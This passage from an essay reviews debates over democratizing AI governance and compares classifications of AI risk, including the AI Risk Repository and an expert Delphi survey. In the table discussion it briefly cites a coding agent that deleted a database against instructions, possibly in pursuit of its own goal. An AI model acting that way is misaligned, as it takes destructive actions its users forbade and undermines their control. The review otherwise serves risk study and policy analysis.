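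That makes 11 points out of 20, or 55%. Someone who thinks Congress represents everybody adequately might give the last question a 4, and someone who agrees with Lovely might give it a 1, so the total could range from 50% to 65% on that question alone. The separate answers are more informative than the total because they show that the plan has fairly strong technical oversight but much weaker provision for the people affected, the imbalance Garvey complained of in 2018.

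Amodei also has a stake in his own plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single defecting company could put everyone at risk.

### Objections to democratizing AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes having more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He objects that this wider participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

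His point about existing institutions is serious. AI companies already operate under laws that elected legislatures passed, and choosing not to regulate them further is also a legislature's decision. It isn't obvious why a panel of citizens convened by a company should have a better claim to speak for the public.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, reply that regulation is crucial but insufficient. Companies know more about what they are building and can act faster than governments, AI crosses borders, and some governments are not very democratic themselves. They propose six levels for describing how much power an organisation has handed over. Take a company's rules on how far its AI may try to persuade people:

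- At level 0, the company writes the rules alone.
- At level 1, it asks a democratic process for advice, which it may interpret as it likes.
- At level 2, the process produces finished rules, and the company adopts them unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance.
- At level 3, the company cannot veto them.
- At level 4, certain events, such as the release of a new model, automatically start a binding process.
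- At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place.

Most experiments so far are near the bottom of the scale. In 2023 Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system, and later used one of the resulting clauses to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues count this as a move from level 0 to level 1. Lovely calls such exercises little more than "market research", because the company decides what to do with the answers. This criticism is fair at level 1, where Himmelreich's point about legitimacy is also strongest.

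Garvey adds his scores together, so wide participation can offset poor information. The levels also avoid this fault, because Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately from its power. They warn that giving more power to a bad process could bind people to a bad decision.

Garvey accepts that some hierarchy is inevitable because decisions without it can take too long. But he also told Stanford HAI that he wanted policies to slow innovation so that institutions could cope, which suggests some delay would suit him. Ovadya and colleagues say that democratic processes need not be slow if they get enough investment. They see the strongest case for sharing a decision when it affects outsiders who can't reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. This is a better answer than Garvey's because it would mean sharing decisions about the safety tests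 a powerful model must pass before release, but not about the layout of a chat window.

Participation also takes time, and a nurse who works nights can't attend meetings as easily as a retired lawyer. A process open to all may therefore give more influence to people who already have plenty. Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing participants by lot and paying them. Garvey's question about advice for have-nots deals with another part of it.

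Critics also doubt that ordinary people know enough. In the interview, Garvey answers that he doesn't want "mob rule", that prudence is a key part of his framework, and that groups can reach more intelligent decisions than their members would alone. He cites the "wisdom of crowds", but this works best when people judge independently and make different mistakes, which then cancel out. A larger crowd doesn't help if everyone has read the same misleading article. His questions about how well informed the participants are and how deeply they deliberate are a stronger reply to the critics than the "wisdom of crowds".

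Philosophers have not settled the dispute. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but they also say people still disagree about what democratizing AI means and whether it is desirable.

Himmelreich's last objection is the hardest for Garvey to answer, because much of the harm on Garvey's list falls on minorities. A minority can have representatives at every meeting and still lose every vote. Sharing authority among several bodies, as ITE recommends, gives a minority more chances to block a harmful decision but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. A defendant whom a biased program has wrongly rated as dangerous also needs a court that will hear an appeal now, while a citizens' assembly on sentencing software would mostly help later defendants.

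## Later citations and later classifications of AI risk

*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), by Xia, Lu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, cites Garvey's paper in its review of earlier research. The review says that many studies define and sort AI risks "without providing specific solutions for risk assessment and mitigation", and it cites four works as examples. Besides Garvey's paper, these are an article by Perry and Uuk on AI governance and policymaking, a chapter by Sotala on catastrophic scenarios, and a paper by Ciupa and Abney on how to think about AI risk. The review doesn't discuss any of the four individually. The main part of C2AIRA compares 16 frameworks for assessing AI risks published by governments, companies and non-profit organisations, and leaves out academic papers.

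The remark accurately describes Garvey's two pages. He names seven kinds of risk and promises strategies for reducing them, but he doesn't set out any, so the paper wouldn't help a hospital manager decide whether to buy a diagnostic program.

The remark is less fair to Garvey's project. In the companion abstract, Garvey offers his twenty questions as a way to evaluate barriers to democratization and suggest how to overcome them. Thirteen of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues studied also use questionnaires, so the format was normal. However, their questions are mostly for a development team and concern a particular system, such as its purpose and the source of its data, while Garvey's concern how a society makes decisions about a whole technology. The companion abstract would not help the hospital manager much either.

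Many of the 16 frameworks have the same weakness, although Xia and colleagues chose them for being relatively concrete. Only five specify measures for reducing the risks they identify, and four include none. Xia and colleagues also criticise questionnaires for relying on the assessor's subjective judgement, a criticism that applies equally to Garvey's scores. They say the frameworks overlook important people, such as procurers, software architects and interface designers, whereas Garvey would have asked about the patients.

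### Garvey's list and the AI Risk Repository

Researchers have since produced many lists of AI risks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks. They sorted the risks by cause and by kind of harm. The classification by cause covers whether a human or an AI system brings the harm about, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The classification by harm has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

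It is a coincidence that this classification and Garvey's both have seven parts. Slattery and colleagues started from an earlier list of six kinds of risk from language models and revised it until it covered the risks they had collected. The seventh domain covers failures of AI systems themselves. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) also proposes seven categories, but only for risks to democratic societies.

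The table matches Garvey's 2018 dimensions with the nearest parts of the repository.

| Garvey's dimension | Nearest domain in the repository | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Malicious actors and misuse | Good for weapons; arms races come under socioeconomic harm |
| Political | Malicious actors and misuse; misinformation | Good |
| Economic | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Good |
| Social | Discrimination and toxicity | Good for bias; Garvey doesn't mention toxic content |
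| Environmental | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Good, though Garvey only names it |
| Psychophysiological | Human-computer interaction | Uncertain, because Garvey doesn't define it |
| Spiritual | None | Two subdomains come close |
| None | Privacy and security | Missing from Garvey's list |
| None | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Missing from Garvey's list |

The last and most serious gap is the safety and failures of AI systems, which more than three quarters of the 74 documents deal with. The coding agent that deleted a database against instructions has no natural place on Garvey's list. In the repository, the case could go under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones if the agent understood the instructions and pursued another goal anyway, or under lack of capability or robustness if it lost track of them.

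Privacy is a more surprising omission, because the micro-targeting Garvey describes depends on personal data. He treats the data as a means of manipulating voters and doesn't count collecting it as a harm in itself.

The repository has no spiritual domain. Two subdomains come close to the loss of meaning Garvey described in 2020. One, on the loss of human agency, includes people losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and the other covers the devaluation of human effort. Neither covers someone who keeps a job and makes all their own decisions but sees no point in any of it.

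Extinction has no domain of its own in the repository either. A weapon that killed everyone would come under misuse, and a system that did so in pursuit of its own goals would come under system safety. This avoids the mix of subject areas and severity in Garvey's 2019 list. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters, has a similar mix in its seven classes of risk: economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential.

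Despite the gaps, Garvey's coverage was respectable. According to Slattery and colleagues, the average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. A rough count for Garvey's two pages also gives eight: discrimination, echo chambers, disinformation, weapons, lost jobs, arms races, environmental harm and weak governance. A stricter count would exclude environmental harm, which Garvey mentions without explaining. Still, he was writing in 2018, and all but five of the 74 documents date from 2020 or later.

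Garvey's paper is not among the 74. The repository excludes theses, which explains why his 2019 dissertation is missing but not why the conference paper is. Age is not the reason either, because the collection includes documents from 2016 and 2018. Slattery and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords for terms such as "AI", "framework" and "risk", all of which appear in the abstract of Garvey's 2017 version. They may have found the paper in their search but missed it in screening, because they used software to rank the results by likely relevance and stopped with 9,343 of 17,288 records unread. A reviewer could also have rejected it for leaving three of its seven categories unexplained. The collection is still open to suggestions, and 9 of the 78 documents people recommended between March and December 2025 were added.

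The repository's classification of causes records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk. It does not record which humans cause it or who suffers the harm, which is Garvey's main interest. Only 13% of the risks arise before a system's release, when people decide what to build. Slattery and colleagues think this stage may deserve more attention, and Garvey would agree.

### Dimensions as properties of a risk

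In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin uses "dimensions" to mean seven properties of a risk, and doesn't cite Garvey. The table explains each dimension and gives Chin's entries for two of the paper's six risks: an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a war that grows out of countries' race to develop AI.

| Property | What it records | Weapons attack | War from an AI race |
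|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse or accident | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing | Succeeding | Variable |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause the harm | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | One | Variable |
| Linearity | A simple chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Simple chain | Feedback and cascades |
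| Reach | Whether the harm spreads beyond those involved | Contained | Spreads |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | Direct | Consequence |

Under Garvey's scheme, a terrorist using an AI model to design a pathogen and two governments racing each other would both count as military risks, but they need different remedies. A company might stop the terrorist by checking its customers' identities, but those checks would do nothing about the race between governments. Chin therefore attaches possible remedies to each property, and also traces how each risk might develop from a hazard to an event to a harm.

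Some of the entries are doubtful. Calling the harm from a biological attack contained is strange, since most victims would have had nothing to do with the attacker or the model. The method is also less informative about harms that arise from society as a whole. War and environmental risk each have three "variable" entries out of seven.

The two schemes can be used together, with Garvey's list helping someone notice that a risk involves a war, an election or a labour market, and Chin's properties helping them decide what to do about it.

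### Which risks experts rank highest

To find out which risks matter most, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), several of whom also wrote the repository, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to compare its 24 subdomains. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

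For each risk in their own field, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

Without new measures, the five risks with the highest average severity were:

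- dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons (a 21.5% chance of catastrophe)
- competition between AI developers or states (16.6%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%)
- the concentration of power (18.0%)
- false information (12.8%)

With practical measures, the chance of catastrophe fell but stayed above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

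These results support Garvey's wish for a longer list. His military, political, economic and environmental dimensions all have close counterparts among the leading risks. The experts also disagreed about priorities. When Saeri and colleagues asked them all to pick their top three concerns from the 24 risks, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Discrimination, the main harm in Garvey's social dimension, was not among the top five on any of these measures.

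However, the study doesn't compare these risks with extinction. Its "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A cyberattack that cost 100 billion dollars and killed nobody would qualify. The researchers first set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. The forecast also stops in 2030, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2045 could accept every figure. The results are a good reason to take harms short of extinction seriously, but they don't make extinction any less of a concern.

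The exact percentages may be unreliable. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Different people also rated different risks, and the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163, so small gaps in the ranking mean little.

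The study is also poorly suited to measuring psychophysiological or spiritual harm. Its severity scale covers ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss, civil rights and privacy, but none specifically for mental health or a sense of purpose. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may have missed part of what worried people. If so, a low score for Garvey's least familiar dimensions would reflect the limits of the scale more than the severity of the harm.

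The experts also considered a version of Garvey's question about who creates AI risks and who bears them. They rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and said developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies had most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. This fits Garvey's claim that a small group makes the decisions while most people bear the danger.

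The study gives less support to Garvey's remedy, which is to give affected people more power to reduce the risks. These people received low or moderate ratings for responsibility, partly because, as one expert argued, they lack that power. The study covered who should deal with each risk, but not who should have a say in the decisions that create it.
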